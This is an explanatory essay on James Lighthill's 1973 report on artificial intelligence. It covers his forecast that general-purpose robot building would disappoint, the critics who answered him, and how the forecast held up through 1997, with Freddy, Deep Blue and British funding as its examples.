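# Lighthill's 1973 forecast that robot building would disappoint

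## What Lighthill predicted, and what he meant by building robots

In July 1972 the British mathematician James Lighthill forecast that attempts to build general-purpose robots would disappoint over the next twenty-five years. He made the forecast at the end of a survey of artificial intelligence (AI). The Science Research Council, then the main funder of science in British universities, commissioned the survey and published it in 1973 with comments from four other scientists. Most people now call the survey the Lighthill report and know it mainly for the collapse in British AI funding that followed. Loose paraphrase has since made the forecast sound blunter and broader than it was.

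### An outsider's two months

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and studied the motion of fluids. He had also directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. He had no background in AI. Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wanted an independent report from someone outside the field, and wrote to him in September 1971.

The report's independence is open to doubt. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes the council's worries about whether British AI was delivering what it had promised, and about the cost of the American computers that the two main research groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted to buy. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and concluded that the council had given him some direction before he began. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best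 research stays closely tied to practical problems. If so, he would probably have found it hard to favour a category of research that he had himself defined by its lack of practical use.

Lighthill was open about having spent only two months reading the literature and talking or writing to researchers, and he presented the result as a lay person's "highly personal view". Agar found Lighthill's later estimate of his expenses, which was £491.40 for thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day.

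Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, thought this was not nearly enough. The report credits about fifty people for their work or comments, including the Americans John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nils Nilsson. According to Michie, Lighthill had read the leading Americans but never asked for their opinions, although the United States was putting at least twenty times as much effort into the subject as Britain. Lighthill did not misstate anything, because his sentence introducing the names covers published work as well as letters and conversations. But the people Agar names from Lighthill's consultation list all worked at British institutions, which supports Michie's account.

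### The three categories

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field by what its researchers were ultimately trying to achieve.

Category A was "advanced automation", work meant to replace people with machines for specific industrial, military, mathematical or scientific purposes. Lighthill's examples include reading handwriting, recognising speech, translating between languages, assembling products, proving theorems and working out the structure of a chemical from mass-spectrometer readings. He wanted such work to meet the same tests as any other automation, which meant competing with conventional engineering.

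Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system. Researchers built models of parts of the brain or mind, such as the cerebellar cortex or visual memory, and compared the models' behaviour with data from biology and psychology.

Category B was whatever lay between them. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", since Lighthill saw robot building as the core of the bridge. He used "robot" in an odd sense, to mean an automatic device that "mimics a certain range of human functions" without being intended to replace people in any useful activity. McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this definition excludes the Unimate, the factory arm that everyone else called an industrial robot. It also includes programs that have no body. Lighthill's robots coordinated a camera eye with a mechanical hand, analysed visual scenes, used language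 or solved common-sense problems. They did so inside a small "universe of discourse", the limited world that a program deals with, such as a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks.

Lighthill thought that categories A and C were each more closely related to fields outside AI than to each other. Automation (A) belonged with control engineering and general computer science, and brain modelling (C) with neurobiology and psychology. AI could be a single field only if robot building, the middle category, formed a worthwhile bridge between them, so his forecast about robot building was also a forecast about whether AI would remain one field.

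### The forecast and its hedges

Lighthill dated AI from an article that Alan Turing wrote in 1947, which made the field twenty-five years old. He thought it had produced respectable peaks of achievement in categories A and C, with a valley between them, and he expected the valley to deepen over the next twenty-five years. This forecast is in the report's last section, "The next twenty-five years", which contains four claims. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the section along with the comments of 1973.

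1. General robots will fall short of their aims. Work in category B "may well have been found increasingly disappointing" as the more generalised robots "fail to reach their more grandiose aims".
2. Category B will lose prestige and then funding. Continued failure "may cause progressive loss of prestige", and a drop in funding "will ultimately follow".
3. The useful robots will go elsewhere. Some, built as models of how people use language or solve problems, "will become integrated with work in category C". Others, "aimed at practical tasks" such as engineering assembly, will join category A.
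4. AI will split. The growing distance between A and C will end in something "amounting practically to fission", as each area's ties to its own applications "rupture the always fragile unity" of AI as a concept.

Lighthill worded some of his predictions more firmly than others. He used "may well" for the disappointing robots and "may" for the lost prestige. He used "will" for the loss of funding, but only as a consequence of the lost prestige. He used "will" without any such condition for the absorption of the useful robots and for the split. The prediction people remember, about robots, is therefore among his more cautious ones, and he committed himself furthest on the fate of AI as a field.

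Lighthill also expected "very substantial further progress" in certain areas within A and C, though he did not expect a striking success in every area on his lists. He ended by calling the whole forecast a "broad-brush view, unspecific in matters of detail", which is fair, since he named no task that a robot would still fail at in 1997 and no level to which funding would fall.

The forecast's dates are clearer. Twenty-five years from July 1972 is July 1997. Lighthill set the end of the century as an outer limit and regarded any speculation beyond it as "too uncertain to justify mentioning".

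Earlier in the report, Lighthill passed on a related view with a slightly later deadline. He wrote that people who had studied the work on problem-solving programs had generally concluded that it was unrealistic to expect, in the 20th century, "highly generalised systems that can handle a large knowledge base effectively" while learning or organising themselves. He contrasted this view with letters he had received, in which "able and respected scientists" described possibilities including an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machine intelligence beyond the human level by 2000. Lighthill clearly sided with the sceptics. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever", chiefly because of the combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger.

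Lighthill predicted that category B would lose standing and money while its useful parts left. A field can decline like that for decades with people still working in it, but later summaries often have him predicting that researchers would abandon the category. The misreading is understandable because his critics took the report as an argument for stopping. McCarthy (1973), in *Outline of Debate Presentation*, his notes for a televised debate with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London, warned against "a decision to abandon work in artificial intelligence". McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled objecting in that debate that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and Lighthill replying that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC cut the exchange, so the story depends on McCarthy's memory, and he also dates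 the debate a year late.

Lighthill did not say that general AI was impossible. He came closest in a passage about category C, where he wrote that the brain's capacity to organise itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". The stronger claim probably comes partly from the billing for the televised debate, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. It presents him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. It sets no time limit on that pessimism, and the word "mirage" implies that such a robot would never arrive. The report's own forecast was narrower and covered only twenty-five years.

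### Hard cases

Lighthill sorted research by its purpose, so the same machine can move to another category if its purpose changes. The subject of the research is little help in placing it. Scene analysis appears in his lists for both B and C, and work on language appears in all three categories (machine translation in A, conversation with robots in B, and the psychology of language in C).

Lighthill put chess in B. Games such as chess are his first example of a robot's limited world, and he treated chess programs, which then played at about the level of an English county club player, as a good test of whether general machine intelligence was near. Michie also read him as putting chess in B. McCarthy's review lists computer chess under A, but adds that people often write chess programs to study intelligent behaviour and not for the sake of the chess. Judging by Lighthill's text, McCarthy was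 wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because a chess program takes the place of a human being at something. It stays out of A only because Lighthill did not count chess as useful work.

Michie contrasted chess with a robot that packs parcels. Parcel packing belongs in category A because Lighthill listed container packing there. The same robot arm therefore belongs in category B when it stacks coloured blocks to test a theory of planning and in category A when it stacks parcels for a freight company.

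Lighthill also put assembly robots in category A. He thought factory assembly might well be one of the category's most promising areas, and he pointed to a £40 million Japanese government programme. This makes his third claim somewhat inconsistent. He forecast that robots "aimed at practical tasks" would move from B to A, but by his definition a robot is not meant for useful work, so strictly they were never in B.

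Machines for dangerous places are harder to classify. Lighthill's category A includes devices that the armed forces, space agencies or fire services might want, able to carry out "a far wider range of actions" in response to what they perceive. This is close to what most people would call a general-purpose robot, one that can do many different tasks in places it wasn't specially programmed for. So a machine belongs in B because it has no job to do, not just because it is general. At least one of Lighthill's contemporaries drew the line differently. Agar cites a letter of December 1973 that gave a planned American Mars "crawler" as a practical example of category B work, although Lighthill had listed space exploration under A.

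The most important case at the time was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It held a conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. When told to stack one block on another, it recorded the move as done. It queried ambiguous or impossible commands and answered questions about how the table looked now and earlier. Some researchers told Lighthill that Winograd's thesis had revived their faith in AI as a single field, and he added a postscript to address it.

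In the postscript, Lighthill praised the thesis but wrote that his view of category B "remains unmodified". He agreed that the program "can properly be described as a Robot", and that building it had succeeded far beyond anything in the "unrewarding world of eye-hand machines". But he placed its main contribution in category C, as a step towards understanding how people use language. He also noted that a large computer had been barely sufficient for a slow conversation about a very small world.

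Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex and the first of the four commentators, thought this misleading. He wrote that Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in category B, including programming languages developed by others and a grammar much like one by William Woods. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, was less willing to credit AI. Sutherland counted among category B's insights that a program cannot finish with a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, but Needham had met that idea in computational linguistics sixteen years earlier, "when it was not new". Needham's point weakens the case that the ideas came from AI, but it doesn't support Lighthill's decision to credit the program mainly to C, because by Lighthill's own account Winograd had built a robot that worked.

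### What the critics wanted B to stand for

Three of Lighthill's critics said that he had left out the main subject. Sutherland redefined B to stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms could give rise to intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and work out the general principles behind them. He showed how this differs from category C with the example of human short-term memory, which can hold only about seven items. A researcher modelling the mind has to reproduce that limit, but someone studying intelligence as such can ignore it as an accident of the human brain. Automatic aircraft landing shows the difference from category A. A sensible engineer guides the plane down a radio beam, which works well but teaches nothing about intelligence.

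Sutherland also defended robots in the ordinary sense. He argued that builders cannot quietly do the hard part for a machine that takes its input straight from the world. He wrote that nobody had appreciated how messy most visual input is until researchers tried to make machines process raw pictures.

Michie called the missing subject "intelligence theory", an attempt to set out the design principles of intelligent systems wherever they occur. He saw robots as test equipment and compared them to wind tunnels. Nobody would call building wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, he argued, because the real bridge is aerodynamics. He admitted that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still "at a primitive stage". Agar points out the irony that Michie himself had drawn the field as a dumbbell in a report to the same council published in 1965, with automation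 at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two maps are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly. However, the bridge in Michie's version was a "channel of communication" rather than a robot laboratory.

McCarthy defined AI's main scientific activity as the study of information and problem solving, independent of applications and of how people or animals solve problems. He wrote that chess seems to need look-ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". None of Lighthill's three categories covers this study. McCarthy complained in his debate notes that the report does not recognise it "even as a proposition to be refuted", and in 1990 he was still saying that the classification had never won acceptance.

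All three definitions assume that intelligence has general principles to find. Needham, who mostly agreed with Lighthill, saw that this was the point in dispute. He named one such principle, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about searches that use estimates to decide where to look next, but added, "I do not personally think there is much to dig for here". Bushell puts the remaining commentator, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, firmly on Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins did think AI's main scientific value was in what it could reveal about human thought. But he also wrote that he sympathized with Sutherland's redefinition, because the same general problems kept coming up in different parts of what he proposed to call "cognitive science". So Needham was the only one of the four who was content with category B roughly as Lighthill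 had drawn it.

### Could category B have succeeded?

Sutherland suspected that Lighthill might be "attributing achievements in area B to area C". Similarly, Lighthill put the new list-processing languages, which let programmers handle symbols as easily as numbers, under category A. He described them as spin-off from work there and from "associated work in category B", but Sutherland said that researchers in category B had developed nearly all of them.

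The definition of category B is a more serious problem than the few disputed credits. A robot that does useful work counts as automation, and one that explains something about the mind counts as brain research. Category B is left with the robots that have not yet done either, so it was easy to predict that they would disappoint.

This weakens some of the four claims more than others. The third, that useful robots would end up in A or C, is nearly true by definition, so Lighthill deserves little credit if it came true. The second and fourth are less affected because they concern prestige, money and the unity of a field, and budgets and university departments leave records, though someone still has to decide whose budget counts as category B's.

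Lighthill's own wording provides a way to judge the first claim. He measured failure against the "stated aims" of the work, and the builders' aims do not change when a factory buys their robot. If they set out to make a general machine, the robot counts for category B if they succeeded and against it if they failed, however it was later used. According to Lighthill, the early enthusiasts wanted a robot that could imitate both the way people guide their hands by sight and the way they use common sense to solve everyday problems.

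## Why he expected general-purpose robots to fail

Lighthill believed that attempts to build a general-purpose robot had gone badly by 1972, and he expected the causes to last. He never set out his reasons as a single argument, but apart from this poor record they were roughly as follows. Any program that searches through possibilities soon has too many to search. Programs that avoid this problem do so by using human knowledge of one narrow subject, which chess seemed to confirm. Research also does best when a practical application guides it, and robot building had none. His critics answered these points between 1972 and 1974, partly in the comments that Chilton Computing reproduces.

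### The record of eye-hand machines

According to Lighthill, robots that joined a camera to a mechanical hand had disappointed almost everyone. Telling everyday objects apart took a lot of computer time, even when their shapes differed markedly and the background was fairly clean. Coordinating eye and hand was a formidable engineering problem, even if the goal was only to match what an octopus can learn. Some able researchers had joined the work knowing it was unlikely to succeed, and they now saw "negligible hope" of approaching human performance. Many theorists had stopped using the camera and hand, and instead typed in statements about where the blocks were so they could study the reasoning alone.

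Sutherland replied that missed forecasts are irrelevant to the merit of what researchers have achieved. He thought it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of human evolution in twenty-five years. He also denied that the leading researchers were disenchanted, and said a visit to the MAC project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would dispel the idea. Lighthill named no laboratory and cited no report to support his claim of disenchantment, so his readers could not check it.

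Sutherland argued for using real cameras because of what they had revealed about vision. Real pictures are noisy, so a program finds lines where there is no edge and misses edges that are there. It therefore can't simply go from picture points to lines, then to regions, then to solid objects. It has to work out which solid object is most plausible, then go back to the picture points and look for the missing edge.

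Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, offered an explanation for the over-optimism. A chess amateur can see that grandmaster chess is deep, but everyone is an expert at finding their way about and putting things together by hand. These skills look simple because people have practised them for most of their waking lives and have forgotten learning them.

Lighthill was making a prediction, and a record of slow progress is fair evidence for one, though Sutherland was right that a missed forecast doesn't make research worthless. The explanation from Lighthill's critics, that the task was harder than anyone had supposed, strengthens his case, since a harder task will probably take longer. The successes of the time don't help the critics much either. Michie reported that a Stanford robot could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, but it worked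 without vision, by mechanical feedback. But nobody could tell from the record whether the difficulty would last five years or fifty.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was that AI researchers had failed to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Sutherland described the problem as a program with *n* choices at each of *r* steps having $n^r$ possible paths.

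Suppose there are 10 choices at each of 12 steps, which makes $10^{12}$ possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second needs about 11.6 days to try them all. A machine ten times faster can manage only one more step in that time. At 20 steps, the original machine would need about three million years. This is why Lighthill said that this explosion in the number of paths cancels out the benefit of faster computers.

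Extra choices also lengthen the search, and this matters more for a general-purpose robot. Giving a robot 20 possible actions at each step instead of 10 multiplies the number of 12-step paths by 4,096, so the search that took 11.6 days would take about 130 years.

Lighthill's critics said that all of this was already known. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. Sutherland said that AI would be a dull subject if computers could behave intelligently just by running enormous searches.

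Heuristics can greatly shorten a search. If a rule of thumb cuts the 10 choices at each step to 3, the 12-step search has 531,441 paths and takes about half a second. Michie gave the example of DENDRAL, a program that works out a chemical's structure from mass-spectrometer readings. One ether had 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL used its stored chemical theory and the readings to cut these to 22,366, and a nuclear magnetic resonance measurement then left only one.

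Sometimes a single fact makes search unnecessary. Michie described a puzzle of McCarthy's that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trial and error is hopeless, but the two missing squares are the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white, so the answer is no.

The reply that the field had always known about the combinatorial explosion is weak, because knowing about an obstacle doesn't remove it. McCarthy admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. The reply about heuristics is much stronger. The formula counts the paths an unguided program would have to try, so it can't show that a well-guided program will fail. It does show that the guidance has to be good and stay good as the problem grows. Even with only 3 choices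 per step, 25 steps take nearly ten days. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, and his remaining objection was about where they came from.

### Knowledge put in by hand

In both automation and robot building, Lighthill found that programs worked only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. DENDRAL was his best example. General problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. He used "heuristic" to mean this stored human knowledge, so he counted a heuristic's success as a success for human intelligence. For instance, a program to find a route through a network needed a person's estimate of how close each point was to the goal.

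Conventional engineering was also doing well without general intelligence. Lighthill pointed to an automatic aircraft landing system that the British authorities were satisfied would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy replied that such a system relies on a radio beam and a straight runway that someone has guaranteed to be clear. A plane that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid the cows and potholes would need AI. This answers the comparison with engineering well, but McCarthy added that AI was not nearly ready to drive a car in an uncontrolled environment, which he thought was even harder.

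Lighthill's critics mostly agreed with him about the need for knowledge. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote the block-stacking program SHRDLU. In it, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". A reader can tell at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second, but only by knowing a good deal about politics. Michie concluded that a program able to resolve such ambiguities in any text might need as much knowledge as the people who wrote the text.

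McCarthy thought Lighthill had mistaken the research problem for a disappointment. Nobody yet knew how to represent ordinary knowledge of the world in a computer, and most researchers believed they had to make progress on that before a machine could learn much for itself. Sutherland argued that although each heuristic applied to a narrow subject, the methods for combining heuristics were general. In the programming languages he had in mind, a program compared its current data with descriptions of its stored procedures and ran the procedure that matched best. If that failed, it could go back and try another.

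Needham's own examples of heuristics support his doubts about general principles. One is to look for a letter from the Science Research Council in the file marked "SRC", and another is to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. Both are sensible, but neither helps with the other's problem. The one general result he named, the theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, has much the same limit. It guarantees that a guided search will still find the shortest route if its estimates never exaggerate the distance left, but it doesn't supply those estimates.

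Lighthill's observation therefore stands. His critics added evidence for it, and it held up for some time. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), a former civil servant's review of the report, found that programs for questioning databases in ordinary English still worked best in narrow domains. Machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected, though largely through conventional computing and ever larger dictionaries. But Lighthill's conclusion that aiming for generality isn't worthwhile follows only if people have to supply a program's knowledge themselves, one subject at a time.

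### Chess as the test

Lighthill had good reasons for treating chess as a test. The game has so many possible positions that a computer's speed would not necessarily decide the result. Lack of effort could hardly explain a failure, because computer manufacturers had paid for a good deal of work, hoping that a spectacular win over a strong human player would help sell their machines. After some twenty-five years, the best programs had reached only "experienced amateur standard", and chess masters beat them easily.

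These programs looked a few moves ahead. Each program listed its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, until it had to stop. An evaluation function then scored each final position by adding up its features, with more weight on the important ones. The program worked backwards from these scores to choose its move, assuming that each side would pick the move that was best for itself. Lighthill credited most of the skill to the people who had devised the evaluation function. He thought the computer contributed speed, reliability and obedience.

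McCarthy said that Lighthill was wrong about how chess programs worked, and in his notes for the televised debate he called the error "Lighthill's goof on chess". Lighthill had assumed that the evaluation function was what mattered. The first people to write chess programs had assumed the same, until experiments showed that the choice of which moves to examine mattered even more. When a program blundered, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play. Newer programs concentrated on choosing which moves to examine, and often had simpler evaluation functions than the old ones.

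McCarthy was right on the technical point, but it barely weakens Lighthill's argument, because people also wrote the rules for choosing which moves to examine, so the intelligence still came from them. McCarthy was not much more hopeful about the near future. He had a £250 bet that programs would improve on amateur standard by 1978, and wrote that he would be disappointed to lose but not extremely surprised. He expected master-level play to require a way to give programs general patterns of position. Both men thus took strong chess as a sign of something close to human understanding. Later machines undermined that assumption by winning largely through fast search.

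Draughts fitted Lighthill's argument less well than chess did. The American programmer Arthur Samuel had written a draughts program that stored and reused the results of its earlier calculations. Michie reported that it eventually learned to play like a good county player, far better than Samuel, and that this had helped to discredit the idea that "you only get out what you put in". Lighthill mentioned draughts as a suitable world for robots but said nothing about Samuel's program. The program showed that a program can become more skilled than its author, although one example in one small game didn't show that learning would work for a robot in a kitchen.

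### Research tied to an application

Lighthill expected automation to advance fastest where researchers took up practical problems and learned the technology and economics of those problems. Robot building, as he defined it, had no field of application to learn from. In computer-aided design, general research dominated the early years, and then several industries developed their own specialised versions. He had seen something similar as chairman of the committee that oversaw Britain's Experimental Cartography Unit, where storing geographical data turned out to need techniques specific to maps.

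Agar argues that Lighthill always held this view, and cites evidence spanning thirty years. Lighthill's 1952 paper on the noise made by moving air founded a new field, but he held it back for sixteen months to rewrite it so that aero-engine designers would understand it. In 1977 he lectured on the "chasm" between examination questions and real-world problems. In a 1982 letter he still objected to people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

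A long-held preference doesn't make Lighthill's conclusion false. He had speculated that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work, and that applies to Lighthill's motives too. McCarthy was less forgiving, and suggested in his notes that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI.

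Lighthill and McCarthy debated at the Royal Institution in June 1973. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) lists the other speakers as Michie and Richard Gregory, professor of neuropsychology at Bristol. In his notes, McCarthy answered the demand for applications by asking, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are convenient, and he thought AI researchers should choose chess and toy blocks for the same reason.

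If Lighthill did say that it was time to give up on turbulence, he was at least applying the same standard to his own field as to AI. The standard looks too strict. McCarthy noted in 1990 that other researchers in fluid dynamics had carried on and made considerable advances. He also wrote that after the US Congress required defence research to have direct military relevance in the early 1970s, the new projects at one major American institution had "sunk without a trace", while people still referred to the earlier ones. He didn't name the institution, and he was hardly a neutral witness.

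Neither side had much evidence beyond anecdotes. Even if Lighthill's principle was right, it is advice about how to organise research. It gives a reason to expect slow progress and limited funding in category B, but it doesn't explain why a general-purpose robot would be hard to build.

### Whether machines could learn

Lighthill's forecast depends most on the claim that people would have to program generality by hand. If a person has to write heuristics for every subject, a general-purpose robot needs someone to prepare it for everything it might meet. The forecast depends less on the field's poor record, which might have improved, or on the combinatorial explosion, which heuristics could limit wherever someone knew enough to write them.

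According to Michie's article, the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back had a hand-written routine for every probable situation. This was feasible because fairly simple equations described its world completely. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine. The stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked, it may be raining, and there are other people about; nobody can write a routine for each combination.

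A machine that learned for itself would avoid the problem, but Lighthill thought that learning would also run into the combinatorial explosion. Programs that improved at recognising words by hearing more speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. At the time, nobody thought learning programs could be applied to chess. His critics could not point to anything much better, apart from Samuel's draughts player. Sutherland admitted that no one could see how to make a program create its own heuristics. Michie said that inductive generalisation, the ability to draw general rules from examples, was the most interesting capability of all and the least well understood. But they disagreed with Lighthill about the future. Sutherland said that nobody could yet know how far or how soon such systems would develop, and he described Lighthill's doubts about large stores of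 knowledge as "almost an act of faith".

Sutherland had a point, because Lighthill had evidence that the learning programs of 1972 were weak but gave no argument that all learning programs must be. The combinatorial explosion defeats a program that learns by trying combinations one after another, but it is much less clear that it defeats one that starts with rough numerical settings and adjusts them a little after each mistake. Neural networks can learn in this second way. Lighthill discussed them under category C, as possible models of memory and classification in the brain, but did not consider whether they might give a robot its knowledge. By 1990, Lam reported, companies were selling software that emulated such networks. It took in past data and changed the weights on its connections until it produced the right output. Lam noted that Lighthill had not predicted this, but that the proposed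 uses were still fairly narrow. Learning on a scale that might serve a general-purpose robot was still decades away.

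## How the forecast stood when its twenty-five years ended

No general-purpose robot existed in July 1997, so the prediction people remember came true. Lighthill's predictions about funding and the future of AI as a field were less accurate. The funding prediction is also hard to judge, because his own report affected funding in Britain.

### Freddy and the robots of the 1990s

When Lighthill wrote, the robot he could most easily examine was Freddy, which Michie's group was building at Edinburgh. Lighthill asked to see it in 1972. According to Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Lighthill did not want to see it run or hear its project leaders explain it. Freddy's best-known result came a year later, early in the forecast's twenty-five years.

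Freddy II had two television cameras and a pair of flat palms that hung over a moving table. An operator tipped a heap of wooden parts onto the table, and the robot had to build something from them, such as a toy car. Ambler, Barrow and colleagues (1973), in *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System*, describe two stages. In the first, the robot looked for parts it recognised and laid them out in fixed positions. It treated anything else as a heap and tried to pull out a piece that stuck up. If that failed, it grabbed at the whole heap, and as a last resort it ploughed its hand through the middle. In the second stage, it put the parts together by touch alone. To fit an axle into a hole, it pushed repeatedly while moving in a small spiral until the axle went in.

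The robot took an hour or two to find and assemble the parts and succeeded about nine times in ten. Showing it half a dozen new parts took about two hours, and programming the assembly took between four hours and a day. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives a much longer time, about 16 hours for a car and a boat from one mixed heap, and attributes this to the limited computing power available to control the robot's movements. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless sorting a mixed heap took far longer than sorting two separate ones.

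Freddy's programmers wanted a machine that they could teach a new assembly in a few hours and then leave to work alone, and for simple structures they got one. But Freddy needed rigid, light-coloured parts on a dark table, did almost no planning, and could not recover from an accident during assembly. According to National Museums Scotland, which now displays the robot, when Freddy learned to put scattered pieces into a box, it tried to tidy away the box as well. Its success with simple structures counts against Lighthill's gloomy account of eye-hand machines, but much less against his forecast, which was about "more grandiose aims".

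In *AI in the UK* (Wheeler and Michie, 2001), Michie recalled that he had hoped to find out whether a machine needs physical experience of the world before it can converse intelligently. The project ended long before he could find out.

Freddy's programmers later developed RAPT, a language in which a person could tell a robot to line up a hole with a peg instead of typing in coordinates. In the mid-1980s they tried to make RAPT allow for small errors in the sizes of parts and in the robot's movements. According to the University of Edinburgh account, this attempt "foundered on a combinatorial explosion of computation", and it was unclear whether the problem needed far more powerful computers or a method that required less computation. Work elsewhere also fell short of generality. Heginbotham, Pugh and colleagues (1976), in *A Versatile Variable Mission Assembly Machine*, thought a practical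 machine for assembling many different products was "still far from reality", although industrial robots were already versatile within limited jobs such as paint spraying. In 1990 Lam noted that manufacturers could buy a form of machine vision that found screw holes, but he thought vision in the wider sense was still beyond any machine.

By the mid-1990s the most impressive robots were vehicles. In July 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for about 98 per cent of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brake. Later that year a Mercedes equipped by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove to Odense in Denmark. It controlled its speed as well as its steering, and drove about 95 per cent of the distance without help. In July 1997, the month of the deadline, the Sojourner rover drove off its lander onto Mars.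 Controllers on Earth chose its destinations from photographs, and it avoided rocks on the way.

All three vehicles belong in category A, because driving is useful work and Lighthill had listed the exploration of hostile environments there. Honda's P2, unveiled in December 1996, is closer to category B. This humanoid robot, about six feet tall, could walk without cables and climb stairs, but an operator told it what to do and it did no useful work. Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an aim more like those of the early enthusiasts. In 1993 it began building Cog, an upper body with cameras and arms, hoping that humanlike intelligence would develop as the robot acted on the world. By 1997 Cog had learned to point at things it saw.

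None of these robots could have done another's task, and none combined skilled hands with common sense. Lighthill's first claim was therefore clearly right. The cars came nearer to success than McCarthy's remarks of the early 1970s would have suggested, though they drove mostly on main roads with a person ready to take over.

### From McCarthy's bet to Deep Blue

Chess was Lighthill's test of whether general machine intelligence was near. McCarthy had staked £250 in a bet with David Levy, a Scottish chess master, that a program would beat Levy by 1978. In August 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the time, by 3½ games to 1½, and McCarthy lost his money. Programs reached master standard in the early 1980s. In May 1997, two months before the forecast's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

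This contradicted none of Lighthill's predictions, since he had never said that programs would keep losing to masters. Deep Blue also worked much as he had described. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with an evaluation function whose chess knowledge came from its engineers and the grandmasters who helped them. Wheeler, then at a research laboratory in Brussels, wrote in Wheeler and Michie that "pure horsepower" had won in the end. The sponsor was also of the kind Lighthill had described, a computer manufacturer with machines to sell.

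The win did weaken his claim that the combinatorial explosion cancels out the benefit of faster computers. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. A program that tried all of them would have to run 35 times faster to look one move further ahead (counting each player's move separately), so a computer a million times faster would gain fewer than four moves. But chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line of play as soon as it is clear that one side would never allow it. At best, this reduces the effective number of choices from 35 to its square root, about six. The same increase in speed then gains nearly eight moves. The number of positions to search still grows exponentially, as Lighthill said, but the engineers' computer could search far enough ahead to beat the best human player.

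Deep Blue also showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, since it could beat the world champion and do nothing else. The weak chess programs of 1972 were therefore little evidence that general intelligence was remote, though Lighthill's conclusion held up better than this argument for it.

### What happened to the money

Lighthill expected category B to keep failing, then lose prestige, and only then lose funding. In Britain the cut came almost at once. Michie points out that in June 1972 the Science Research Council had published a review by its Computing Science Committee that marked out machine intelligence for increased support. Flowers had asked for Lighthill's report on a personal basis, and it never went formally to the full council. The Freddy project lost its support in February 1973, seven months after the date on Lighthill's report and two months before the report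 was published. Michie says the collapse in funding then drove many trained researchers overseas.

Michie had led the project, so he was hardly neutral, and his account makes the break sound more abrupt than it was. Ambler (2009), in *Robot memories*, recalls that Freddy stayed in use until 1980, in its last years on a computer that Edinburgh's computing centre ran for the research council. Ambler and others developed RAPT during this period. Michie later found a commercial sponsor for a successor, Freddy 3, in Glasgow. The American company Westinghouse paid for it in recognition of other work by Michie's institute that was saving the company over $10 million a year in refining uranium fuel.

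British AI in general recovered in the early 1980s. Lam thought this was mainly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Britain's own programme, Alvey, brought together companies and universities. According to Michie, its officials were so wary of Lighthill's verdict that they avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and wrote of "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. An official reviewer credited this part of Alvey with adding 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes the overall conclusion of Alvey's final evaluation as downbeat, with leading British participants such as GEC and Plessey losing ground. In any case, Alvey spent its money largely on work that Lighthill would have put in category A, including speech recognition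 and programs that stored expert knowledge.

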